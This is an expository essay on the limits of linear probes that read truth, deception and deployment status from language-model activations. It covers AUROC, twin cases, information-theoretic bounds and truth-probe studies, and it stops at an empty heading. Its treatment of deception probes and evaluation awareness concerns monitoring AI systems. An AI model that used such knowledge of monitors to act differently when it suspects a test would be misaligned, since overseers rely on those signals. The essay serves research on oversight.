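# Limits of Reading Truth, Deception and Deployment from a Language Model's Internal States

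## What is a probe, and when does a property depend on the world outside the model?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to predict a property of what the network is processing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviews the method's use in language research, where the property is usually linguistic, such as a word's part of speech. Safety researchers now train probes on large language models to predict whether a statement is true, whether the model is deceiving someone, or whether a conversation is a test or real use. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) gives two reasons for this interest. A model's written reasoning does not always match the computation behind its answer, and a probe needs a fraction of the compute required to run a second model as a monitor.

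A probe's only input is numbers from inside the model. But truth depends partly on how the world is, deception partly on what a listener comes to believe, and deployment partly on who is at the other end of the conversation. So when a probe for one of these properties fails, the cause may be how researchers trained it, or it may be that the property depends on things outside the model. More training data helps only with the first problem.

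### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes probabilities for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the transformer, the standard design, does this. The transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part takes the vector as input and adds its output back to the vector.

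The running total is called the residual stream. At any point, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Anything a layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it.

Activations are the vectors of numbers a model computes at each layer and token while processing text. In research on probes, the word usually means the residual stream after one chosen layer at one chosen token. Researchers often choose the last token of a sentence because attention can carry information from the whole sentence to that position. Bajwa and Poesio also try averaging over several tokens and learning which tokens to weight most.

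*Conditional probing* (2021) defines a representation as a deterministic function of the input. With the weights fixed, the same tokens produce the same activations. The randomness in a chatbot's replies enters later, when the software draws the next token from the model's probabilities. Rounding can differ slightly between computers, but those differences are unrelated to events in the world.

### Training a probe on six sentences

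Suppose a researcher writes three true sentences ("Paris is in France", "Iron is a metal", "Spiders have eight legs") and three false ones ("Paris is in Peru", "Iron is a gas", "Spiders have six legs"). The researcher runs each through the model and saves the activation at the last token. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but in this example they have two. The true sentences give (3, 2), (2, 3) and (4, 1), and the false ones give (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1).

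The simplest linear probe takes the difference between the class averages. The true sentences average (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 1), so the direction is

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-} = (3,2) - (1,1) = (2,1).$$

The researcher scores a new sentence with activation $x$ by computing $\theta \cdot x$, which here is twice the first number plus the second. A higher score counts as "more likely true", and $\theta$ is a candidate truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. The other common method is logistic regression, which searches for the flat boundary that best divides the two classes and uses the direction perpendicular to it. Both methods are linear because they reduce the activation to one number by a weighted sum.

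Success on the training sentences is weak evidence, because a flat boundary in several thousand dimensions can separate six points under almost any labelling, even a random one. The researcher therefore needs to test the probe on sentences that were not used in training. Even those results may not show what the probe has learned. "Iron is a metal" is true, but it is also a far more common sentence than "Iron is a gas", so a probe that ranked sentences by how likely they are as text would do well on this dataset without measuring truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the concern that its own truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

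### Scoring the probe: AUROC

Five new sentences, with invented activations, give the following scores.

| Sentence | Label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima is in Peru | true | (4, 2) | 10 |
| Gold is a metal | true | (2, 2) | 6 |
| Lima is in Japan | false | (1, 3) | 5 |
| Ants have six legs | true | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Gold is a gas | false | (1, −1) | 1 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Three true and two false sentences make six true-false pairs. The true sentence scores higher in every pair except one, where the sentence about ants scores below "Lima is in Japan", so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

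AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but accuracy also depends on a threshold. The average training scores of the two classes are 8 and 3, so we can set the threshold halfway between them, at 5.5. The probe then gets four of the five sentences right. If a change of format adds 5 to every score, the order stays the same and the AUROC is still 0.83. But all five scores now exceed 5.5, so the probe labels every sentence true and gets only three right. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found a similar shift when it applied a probe trained on plain text to statements inside a chat format. The general level of the scores changed, but the probe still ranked the statements well, with an AUROC of 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 on Qwen 3 8B. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC even when nobody knows what threshold to use.

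Another property of AUROC matters when a dataset has two labels. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, labels each of a model's answers for whether it is correct and for whether the model judges it correct when asked in a separate yes-or-no question. The second label records endorsement, the model's own judgement that a statement or answer is correct, whether or not it is. The two labels usually agree, and an answer on which they disagree is a conflict case. In Lu's example, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then gives that answer a 0.86 probability of being correct.

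In a test set made only of conflict cases, every correct answer is one the model rejects and every wrong answer is one it endorses, so the labels are exact opposites. Say that two correct but rejected answers score 2 and 4, and three wrong but endorsed answers score 3, 5 and 6. For correctness, the probe has one of the six pairs in the right order (4 above 3), an AUROC of 1/6. For endorsement it has the other five, an AUROC of 5/6. The sum is 1, and it has to be. With $P$ the positive examples, $N$ the negative ones and $s$ the score,

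$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{p \in P}\sum_{n \in N}\left[\mathbf{1}(s_p > s_n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_p = s_n)\right].$$

Swapping the labels reverses each pair, so a score of 1 becomes 0, a score of 0 becomes 1, and a tie still scores one half. Each pair's scores before and after the swap add up to 1, so the two AUROCs also add up to 1.

A probe tested only on conflict cases therefore cannot do well on both labels. A probe with an AUROC far below 0.5 is still informative, because an AUROC of 0.17 for correctness is an AUROC of 0.83 for endorsement. The identity holds only when both AUROCs are computed from the same scores. Lu also fits separate directions for correctness and for endorsement and tests each against its own label, so those two results can both be high or both be low.

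### World-dependent properties and twin cases

Keir Starmer was British prime minister until July 20, 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced him, as Lawless reported in *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade* (2026). Suppose a language model finished training earlier that year and its weights have not changed since. A researcher gives it the sentence "Keir Starmer is the prime minister of the United Kingdom" on July 19 and again on July 21, with no date and no access to the news, and saves the activations each time. The weights and tokens are the same, so the activations are identical and any probe gives the same score on both days, even though the sentence was true on July 19 and false on July 21.

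A property is world-dependent if it can differ between two situations even when the model, its input and its activations are the same. Two such situations are twin cases. This adapts an older test from the philosopher David Lewis, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) quotes. He held that perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties but differ in their extrinsic ones when their surroundings differ. The encyclopedia's standard example of an extrinsic change, which is similar to the prime minister example, is that Xanthippe became a widow when Socrates died, though his death in itself changed nothing in her.

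The example also works with the date held fixed, which matters because a present-tense sentence arguably makes a different claim each day. We can compare July 21 as it was with July 21 as it would have been had Starmer withdrawn the resignation at the last moment. The model, trained months before, is the same in both cases, and so is the claim. This version also covers prompts that include the date. The prompts for July 19 and July 21 then differ, and the activations may too, but on either date both would have been the same had the political outcome been different.

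A matching question and answer are not enough to make two cases twins. One of Bajwa and Poesio's test sets has 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version, in which the user's question and the assistant's answer are identical. Only the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation, differs. That prompt is part of the model's input, so attention can carry its content into the activations over the answer, where a probe may find a difference. Similarly, a model given a news report of Starmer's departure has different activations from one that is not.

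A probe for a property that depends on the outside world can still be useful, because most facts in a typical dataset do not change between training and testing. How much activations can reveal about an outside fact depends on how strongly the two are statistically related. But the probe's accuracy can change even when the probe does not. ABC News' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) reports that Nvidia brought Huang back in November, less than two weeks after his resignation. A frozen model's truth probe that scored "Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia" as true throughout would have been right, then wrong for some days, then right again.

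Arithmetic statements have no twin cases once the meaning of their symbols is fixed, because no change in the outside world could make 14 × 14 equal 197. If a probe scores "14 × 14 = 197" as true, the error must come from the model or the probe's training, not from missing information about the world.

Researchers can also avoid twin cases by defining truth differently. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a statement as true if its probability given the model's internal knowledge reaches a threshold. The same statements then count as "true" for two copies of the same model, whatever happens in Downing Street. This property is legitimate to measure, and a probe may well find it, but it is much closer to endorsement than to truth.

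### What truth, deception and deployment require

Deception has the most complicated conditions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard philosophical view, that to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. Whether language models have intentions is disputed, so the entry below allows for a functional counterpart of intention.

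| Property | Required inside the model | Required outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| A statement is true | Nothing; the model may endorse it or reject it | The facts are as the statement describes |
| The model deceives someone | An intention, or something that works like one, to cause a false belief | A listener who forms the belief as a result, and facts that make it false |
| The model is really deployed | Nothing; the model may treat the conversation as real or as a test | The conversation is part of actual use and not an evaluation |

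Truth, deception and deployment all depend on the world outside the model, but only deception also requires something inside it, the intention to deceive. A probe could in principle detect that intention without showing whether the listener believed the model. Truth and deployment have no internal part to detect, but each has a related internal state. For truth, it is endorsement. For deployment, it is evaluation awareness, which means that the model treats its situation as a test, in words or only in its activations. These states are the natural targets for a probe, and in ordinary data they may correlate with truth and deployment closely enough to be mistaken for them.

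### Correlation, representation and fact

The claim that a probe "detects truth" can mean three things, each requiring different evidence: that the probe's score correlates with truth on some dataset, that the model represents statements as true or false, or that a given statement is true.

An AUROC measures correlation, and only for the examples in the test set. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for saying that a model represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in performing its task, and the activations must be able to get the property wrong. Harding proposes testing the second criterion by erasing the information, leaving the rest of the activation alone, and looking for a change in what the model does. To illustrate the third, Harding gives the example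 of a model that rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it has represented the noun "waltzes" as a verb. A probe's score on its own bears only on the first criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) would drop the third, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. That dispute is about how to test for a representation, and it gives no reason to think that whatever a model represents is true.

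The Starmer sentence shows how the three can differ. Suppose a truth probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on a large set of statements, and erasing the information it reads changes the model's answers in the expected way. Then the score correlates with truth and there is good evidence that the model represents the sentence as true, but the sentence is still false on July 21.

This gap enters an experiment through the labels. Harding's framework assumes that every input has its own true label, or a distribution over labels. That assumption is harmless for parts of speech, since the sentence alone determines whether "waltzes" is a noun. But the words of the Starmer sentence don't determine who holds the office, so a researcher who labels it "true" is recording the state of the world on the day of labelling.

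So far, the facts have changed while the meaning of the sentence has stayed the same. Content externalism, the view that what a mental state is about depends partly on its bearer's environment or history, suggests that meaning can also depend on the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* distinguishes this from the way truth depends on the world. Even when a statement's meaning is fixed, its truth depends on whether the facts are as it describes. Its meaning depends on the world if two speakers who are exactly alike inside, but live in different surroundings, can use the same words to talk about different things.

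## How much can activations say about facts outside the model?

The example of the two July days around Starmer's departure shows that some facts outside a model cannot be determined from its activations. It does not show how accurate a probe can be on average across thousands of facts that have left traces in the model's training data. Information theory puts an upper limit on that average accuracy, and the limit depends on how much the training data and the prompt reveal about those facts.

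### How facts reach the activations

Activations depend on the model's weights and on the text it is processing. The weights start as random numbers, and developers adjust them to fit a large body of text and, later, feedback such as human ratings. If we count both the text and the feedback as training data, a fact about the world, such as who holds an office, can affect the activations only through the training data or the prompt. The random starting numbers also affect the activations, but they contain no information about such facts.

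Let $W$ be an outside fact, $D$ the training data, $P$ the prompt, $A$ the activations and $S$ a probe's score. Then

$$W \to (D, P) \to A \to S.$$

The arrows mean that each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. Someone who already had the complete training data and prompt would therefore learn nothing more about $W$ from the activations. The prompt here includes everything the model reads while it works, such as a news report a chatbot finds on the web.

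### The data processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a yes-or-no fact with probability $p$, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$H(W) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The mutual information between the fact and the activations is

$$I(W;A) = H(W) - H(W \mid A),$$

where $H(W \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and equal to $H(W)$ if the activations determine the fact.

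The data processing inequality states that for any chain $X \to Y \to Z$, $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. The proof is one line:

$$I(X;Y) = I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z) \ge I(X;Z).$$

The first step holds because $Z$ adds nothing about $X$ to someone who knows $Y$, and the last because mutual information is never negative. Applied to a probe, this gives

$$I(W;S) \le I(W;A) \le I(W;D,P).$$

The same limit applies whether the probe is linear, a deep neural network, or a second language model that reads every layer at once.

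In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the inequality to probes for grammar. They studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and assumed that no two sentences produce the same activations. In principle, one could then recover the sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A sentence contains enough information to identify parts of speech but not, as with the Starmer sentence, to establish who holds an office.

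A probe's measured performance gives only a lower bound on the information in the activations, because a better probe might extract more. For parts of speech in Basque, Pimentel and colleagues found that a probe on BERT's activations left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, while a probe on fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, left 0.29. But BERT's activations also identify the word, so they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as the fastText vector does. The researchers attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. So a failed probe does not prove that information is missing. To prove that it is missing, we need an argument about where the information could have come from.

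There is one complication, which is that the probe has training data of its own. Suppose a researcher trains a probe in August 2026 on a set that includes the Starmer sentence, labelled false. A flexible enough probe can memorise that example and score the sentence correctly, but the information came from the researcher. Writing $L$ for the probe's labels, the limit for a trained probe is

$$I(W;S) \le I(W;A,L).$$

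It therefore matters whether the test facts also appear in the probe's training set. Even if they do not, the probe can still learn general patterns from its training labels, such as which kinds of office have changed holders most often.

### A thousand office-holders

Suppose a model's training data name the holders of 1,000 offices of two types, and 120 of those people have since left.

| Type of office | Number | Holder has left | Holder still in office | Share that changed |
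|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-turnover | 300 | 90 | 210 | 30% |
| Stable | 700 | 30 | 670 | about 4% |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 880 | 12% |

Suppose also that the activations reveal the type of office and nothing else about who has left. For each type, the most accurate policy is to give the more common answer. That answer is "still in office" both times, so the best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{210 + 670}{1000} = 88\%.$$

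Someone who ignored the activations and always answered "still in office" would do just as well. No probe can beat 88% on these offices without information about individual holders.

The AUROC looks quite different. Let the probe give every high-turnover office a higher score for "has left" than every stable one. There are 120 × 880 = 105,600 pairs of one departed and one remaining holder. The probe ranks a pair correctly when the departed holder had a high-turnover office and the remaining one has a stable office, which happens in 90 × 670 = 60,300 pairs. Pairs of the same type are ties, and there are 90 × 210 + 30 × 670 = 39,000 of them. With ties counting one half,

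$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{60{,}300 + 19{,}500}{105{,}600} \approx 0.76.$$

The uncertainty about whether a given holder has left is 0.53 bits. Knowing the type of office reduces it to 0.44 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.09 bits, a sixth of the initial uncertainty.

An AUROC of 0.76 can thus come entirely from a correlation between the type of office and the chance that its holder changes. The probe gives the same score to a president who resigned last week and one who did not, if both held the same type of office. One way to detect this is to compute the AUROC separately for each type of office, where it falls to 0.5.

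The correlation is still useful. An editor with time to check 200 of the 1,000 names would find 24 departures on average by choosing names at random, but 60, half of the total, by choosing them from the high-turnover offices.

### What probes find in real models

Activations in real models reveal what kind of fact a sentence is about. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau et al., 2024) trained linear probes on six models with 7 billion parameters to separate facts that can change, such as a footballer's team, from facts that cannot, such as a birthplace. The probes reached accuracies between 0.74 and 0.89 on kinds of fact that were absent from their training set, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for a classifier that used only the words of the question templates.

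*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder question, whether a model's activations show that a particular fact has changed. The paper used 1,342 facts from Wikidata, an open database, about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. A fact counted as changed if the answer in April 2026 differed from the answer at the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. On six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 on facts that were not in the probe's training set.

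That score is well above 0.76. If the cutoff dates are right and the prompts contain no news, the data processing inequality rules out the possibility that the models registered events after their cutoffs. The score must then come from patterns in the text before the cutoff, together with what the probe learned from the labels.

One such pattern is how often an office has changed hands in the past. Elbadry and colleagues built a baseline from that alone, with no access to the model. If an office changed hands $\rho$ times a year before the cutoff $\tau$, and the question concerns a later time $t$, the baseline's score is

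$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho(t-\tau)}.$$

On facts with at least one earlier change, this formula reached an AUROC of 0.709, while the probe reached 0.905 on the same questions. So the activations contain more information than past turnover, or at least more than this formula captures. The extra information could include how long someone has served or when a term must end. In one of the study's examples, a model with a September 2022 cutoff named Tom Wolf instead of Josh Shapiro as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. At the cutoff, Wolf was near the end of his second term, and the state's constitution does not allow a third in a row. The model could have learned this from its training data and represented its answer as likely to be out of date, without any news of the succession. This is only a possible explanation, since the experiments do not identify which parts of the training data produce the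 signal.

The probe was weaker on facts for which the training text probably offered less evidence. For facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, its AUROC was 0.777. The researchers also counted how often each fact's office-holders appear near a date or a word such as "former" in Dolma, an open collection of training text they used as a stand-in because the models' own training data are not public. The AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. We would expect this pattern if the probe's information comes from training text.

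In another test, Elbadry and colleagues gave identical prompts to pairs of models with different cutoffs, using facts that changed between the two dates. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher probe score at least 97.5% of the time. The wording of the prompt cannot explain this, so the models or their probes must differ. But each model had its own probe, and the older model should score higher on every fact in the comparison. The result would look the same if the older model's probe gave higher scores in general.

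The labels used to train a probe also affect how many outdated answers it finds. A reviewer with time to check 20% of the answers would catch 63% of the outdated ones using the probe for changed facts, 49% using the turnover formula, and only 29% using a probe of the same design trained on correctness. Training on better labels can therefore let a probe use information that another probe misses, but it cannot supply the new office-holder's name if that name is in neither the training data nor the prompt.

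### Missing information and missing computation

Activations can still contain a lot of information about the world. When Fierro and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 on unchanging facts that have a single answer, it scored 59 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answer, without looking anything up. It must have stored many facts in its weights to do this, and today's models are far more capable. The inequality allows activations to carry all the information in the training data, which includes a lot about most established facts.

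A model may recall false or outdated information in the same way it recalls true information. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge rather than whether its answer is true.

For mathematics, the inequality sets no useful limit. If a prompt claims that a certain 1,000-digit number has exactly two prime factors, the digits determine whether the claim is true, so the prompt contains all the information needed, in the information-theoretic sense. A probe may still fail, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers and the model may not be able to factor the number in that many steps. If the model writes out a long calculation, its activations at the end may reflect the right answer, even though it has received no new facts about the world.

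Mutual information does not reflect this difference. In an example from *Conditional probing*, an encrypted document and its plain version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, though a reader who can't decrypt the document can use only the plain version. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to classical information theory's assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. It points out that mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information, and that AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, reached superhuman strength from the rules alone. The paper proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computation can learn from data.

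Many outside facts fall between these cases. The training data may state that a governor is in a second term and that the law forbids a third, without ever stating when the governor will leave. A model that has not connected these facts might do so with more reasoning. If the governor instead resigns unexpectedly after the training cutoff, reasoning cannot reveal it, so either the model needs a news report or the person using the probe needs to check an outside source.

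### Learning from true statements alone

A detector is limited by its training examples as well as by what the activations contain. The limit from training examples would apply even if the detector had unlimited computing power. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a detector trained only on true statements can learn to recognise a model's hallucinations, meaning fluent but false outputs.

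They build on identification in the limit, a learning problem that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. The problem starts with a list of candidate languages, possibly infinite, where a language is a set of statements. We can think of each language as the set of statements that are true in some possible world. An adversary secretly picks one language, $K$, as the true one and lists its statements one by one in any order. It may repeat statements but must eventually list every one in $K$. After each statement, the learner guesses which language is the true one. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

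In the version for hallucinations, the adversary also picks a set $G$, which represents everything the model outputs. The detector can check whether any given statement is in $G$ or in any given candidate language. After each new example, it has to judge whether $G$ lies inside $K$. The model hallucinates if even one output lies outside $K$. The detector succeeds if its verdict is always correct from some point on.

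Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the set-up using numbers instead of statements. Language $L_i$ consists of all multiples of $i$. If the true language is $L_2$, the even numbers, a model that outputs the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, but a model that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because it outputs odd numbers such as 3 and 9.

Their main theorem is that a detector exists for a collection of languages exactly when a learner can identify every language in it in the limit. Given an identification method, a detector can run it and compare the model's outputs with the method's current guess, which will eventually be right. Given a detector, a learner can treat each candidate language as if it were a model's outputs. The learner discards candidates that lack a statement it has already seen, and the detector eventually rejects those that contain a false statement. The first candidate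 on the list that keeps passing both checks is the true language.

Identification is often impossible. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that it requires every language in the collection to have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members that does not fit inside any smaller language in the collection. Karbasi and colleagues incorrectly state that the multiples fail this condition, though the theorem does not depend on the example. The number $i$ alone is a tell-tale for $L_i$, because any language in the collection that contains $i$ also contains all its multiples. A learner can guess the greatest common divisor of the numbers so far, which is correct as soon as $i$ has appeared.

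A small change makes the task impossible. Suppose the candidate languages are the set of all even numbers and the finite sets {2}, {2, 4}, {2, 4, 6} and so on. A model that outputs all the even numbers hallucinates if the true language is one of the finite sets, but not if it is the set of all even numbers.

The adversary starts by repeating 2. If this went on forever, the true language would be {2}, so any successful detector must at some point answer "hallucinates". The adversary then adds 4 and repeats 2 and 4 until the detector gives that answer again, then adds 6, and so on. Every even number eventually appears, so the true language is the even numbers and the model never hallucinated. But the detector gives the wrong answer infinitely many times, so it fails.

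Labelled errors remove the difficulty. The adversary must now list every number and label whether it belongs to the true language. The detector returns "does not hallucinate" until it reaches a number that is labelled false and that the model outputs, and from then on it returns "hallucinates". If the true language is {2, 4} and the model outputs 6, then 6 will eventually appear with the label "false", and the detector will be right from that point on. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection, meaning one whose members can be arranged in a list.

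The impossibility result does not apply to probes trained on statements labelled true and false, because their training data includes labelled errors. But the positive result offers these probes little support. The successful detector looks up the label of each false output, so it never has to judge an unlabelled statement, which a probe must do to be useful. The theorem also leaves open how many labels are enough and where they come from, although researchers can obtain them by checking answers against outside sources.

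Some kinds of evidence fall between true examples alone and full labels. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees pairs of items and knows only that exactly one item in each pair is positive. A statement and its negation form such a pair. If the candidates for the set of positive items include both a set and its complement, every pair that fits one also fits the other, so no learner can tell which is correct. Pairs can also make learning more robust to errors. If every item except one is positive, each correct pair must contain the exception, so a learner can find it even if a finite number of pairs are wrong. With true examples alone, a single wrong example can make this task impossible.

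The theorem on hallucinations assumes that models have no prompts, every statement is either true or false, the examples contain no errors, and computation is unlimited. The detector may also take any finite time to settle on an answer. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications make their negative result stronger, since real detection has further difficulties. But the standard for success is also very strict. A model fails if even one of infinitely many outputs is false, and the detector must judge this correctly for every order of examples. The researchers suggest studying the weaker goal of detecting whether the share of false outputs exceeds some threshold.

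The theorem also treats a language model as a set of outputs and does not model its activations, so it cannot settle whether access to them would help. In the example with the even numbers, activations would help only if they differed depending on which language was true, and that depends on what the training data revealed. Li and colleagues mention a 2026 result by Peng and colleagues that points to the same condition. If the learner also sees traces of the computation by which a machine accepts members of the true language, identification becomes possible across the standard classes of formal languages. A language model's activations differ from those traces because they come from a machine that produces text, which may or may not be true, rather than one that correctly decides what belongs to the true language.

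## What is the evidence that language models represent truth?

The data processing inequality allows a model to represent whether a statement about well-documented facts is true. Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups reported that models do. They found directions in activation space that separate true from false statements across unrelated topics, and showed that shifting activations along such directions changes a model's answers.

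### Training on five topics and testing on a sixth

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built a dataset of 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. For most topics, they filled in sentence templates from a table. For example, they made a true statement about hydrogen using its atomic number and a false one using another element's. They then trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, on the model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic from the training labels.

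On OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, the classifier averaged 71% accuracy at the best of the five layers tested, compared with about 50% for guessing. On Llama 2 7B it averaged 83%, with 92% for cities and 69% for chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training text covers cities more thoroughly than elements. The same classifier trained on BERT's activations reached only 54%. OPT itself also reached only 54% when it was given a few labelled examples and asked whether a statement was true.

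They also compared the classifier with the probability OPT assigns to each sentence. OPT gives "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", partly because the first sentence is shorter. The classifier scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62. This is one of a handful of chosen examples, but it shows that the two measures can rank sentences in opposite orders.

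Results were weaker on 245 statements generated by OPT. Accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, although the AUROC was as high as 0.76. The classifier labeled about 70% of the statements true when only about half were. When Azaria and Mitchell used some of the statements to choose a better threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to as much as 71%.

### Finding a direction without labels

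Researchers can label only the statements they can check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

CCS turns each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts: $x_i^+$, which ends with "Yes", and $x_i^-$, which ends with "No". The model processes both. Their activations differ in truth but also in the final word, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and does the same for "No". It then converts each result, $\tilde\phi(x)$, into a number between 0 and 1:

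$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the candidate truth direction, $b$ shifts the threshold, and the logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. CCS picks the $\theta$ and $b$ that minimise the following loss over $n$ questions:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

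The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With this term alone, a probe could reach zero loss by giving 0.5 to every answer. The second term, the confidence loss, prevents this by penalising the smaller probability unless it is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 on that question, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

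The trained probe answers a question by averaging $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. Pairs of statements and negations cannot show which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which is always at least 50%.

They tested six models on ten datasets. With one model excluded because it had been trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and logistic regression trained on labels averaged 83.7%. CCS therefore recovered some, but far from all, of the available information.

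In another test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with questions and wrong answers, to make the models give more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So UnifiedQA's activations still contained the right answers to some questions it now got wrong.

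Many of the ten datasets contain questions about a text in the prompt, such as whether a film review is positive. These questions test how well the model reads the prompt more than what it has learned about the outside world. The loss also doesn't depend on facts about the world. A direction for "most people believe this" could satisfy the loss, because it would also give opposite values to a statement and its negation.

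### Separating truth from likely text

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets to distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for how likely a sentence is as text. They used simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and included opposites such as "is not in" and "is smaller than". In Llama 2 70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability is 0.85 for the cities but −0.63 for the negated cities, because the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false.

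Their main probe uses the same difference of means as the six-sentence example, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. After centring the data, they use one of two formulas:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T} x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class, for reasons other than truth. For example, suppose that true statements have activations $(1+f, f)$ and false ones $(-1+f, f)$, where $f$ averages zero and depends on something unrelated to truth, such as the topic. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$, which is how a true statement's activations differ from a false one's when $f$ is the same. But this direction classifies badly, since a false statement with $f = 4$ scores 6 and a true one with $f = -4$ scores −6. The direction $(1, -1)$ cancels $f$ and gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false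 one −1.

Logistic regression fits a direction like $(1, -1)$, and multiplying the difference of means by $\Sigma^{-1}$ tilts it towards that direction. Marks and Tegmark use the tilted version only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. The example also shows that the direction that best classifies statements can differ from the direction in which truth changes the activations.

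In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, probes trained only on number comparisons labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, even though the two subjects are very different. But true translations are also much more likely as text than false ones, with a correlation of 0.95, so this result alone does not rule out that the probes detect likely text rather than truth.

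Two other results make that explanation less plausible. Adding negated statements about cities to the training set improved accuracy mainly on negated statements about translations, where the correlation between truth and probability is −0.89. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on likely and unlikely non-factual text also did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less likely than false ones.

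### Two dimensions of truth

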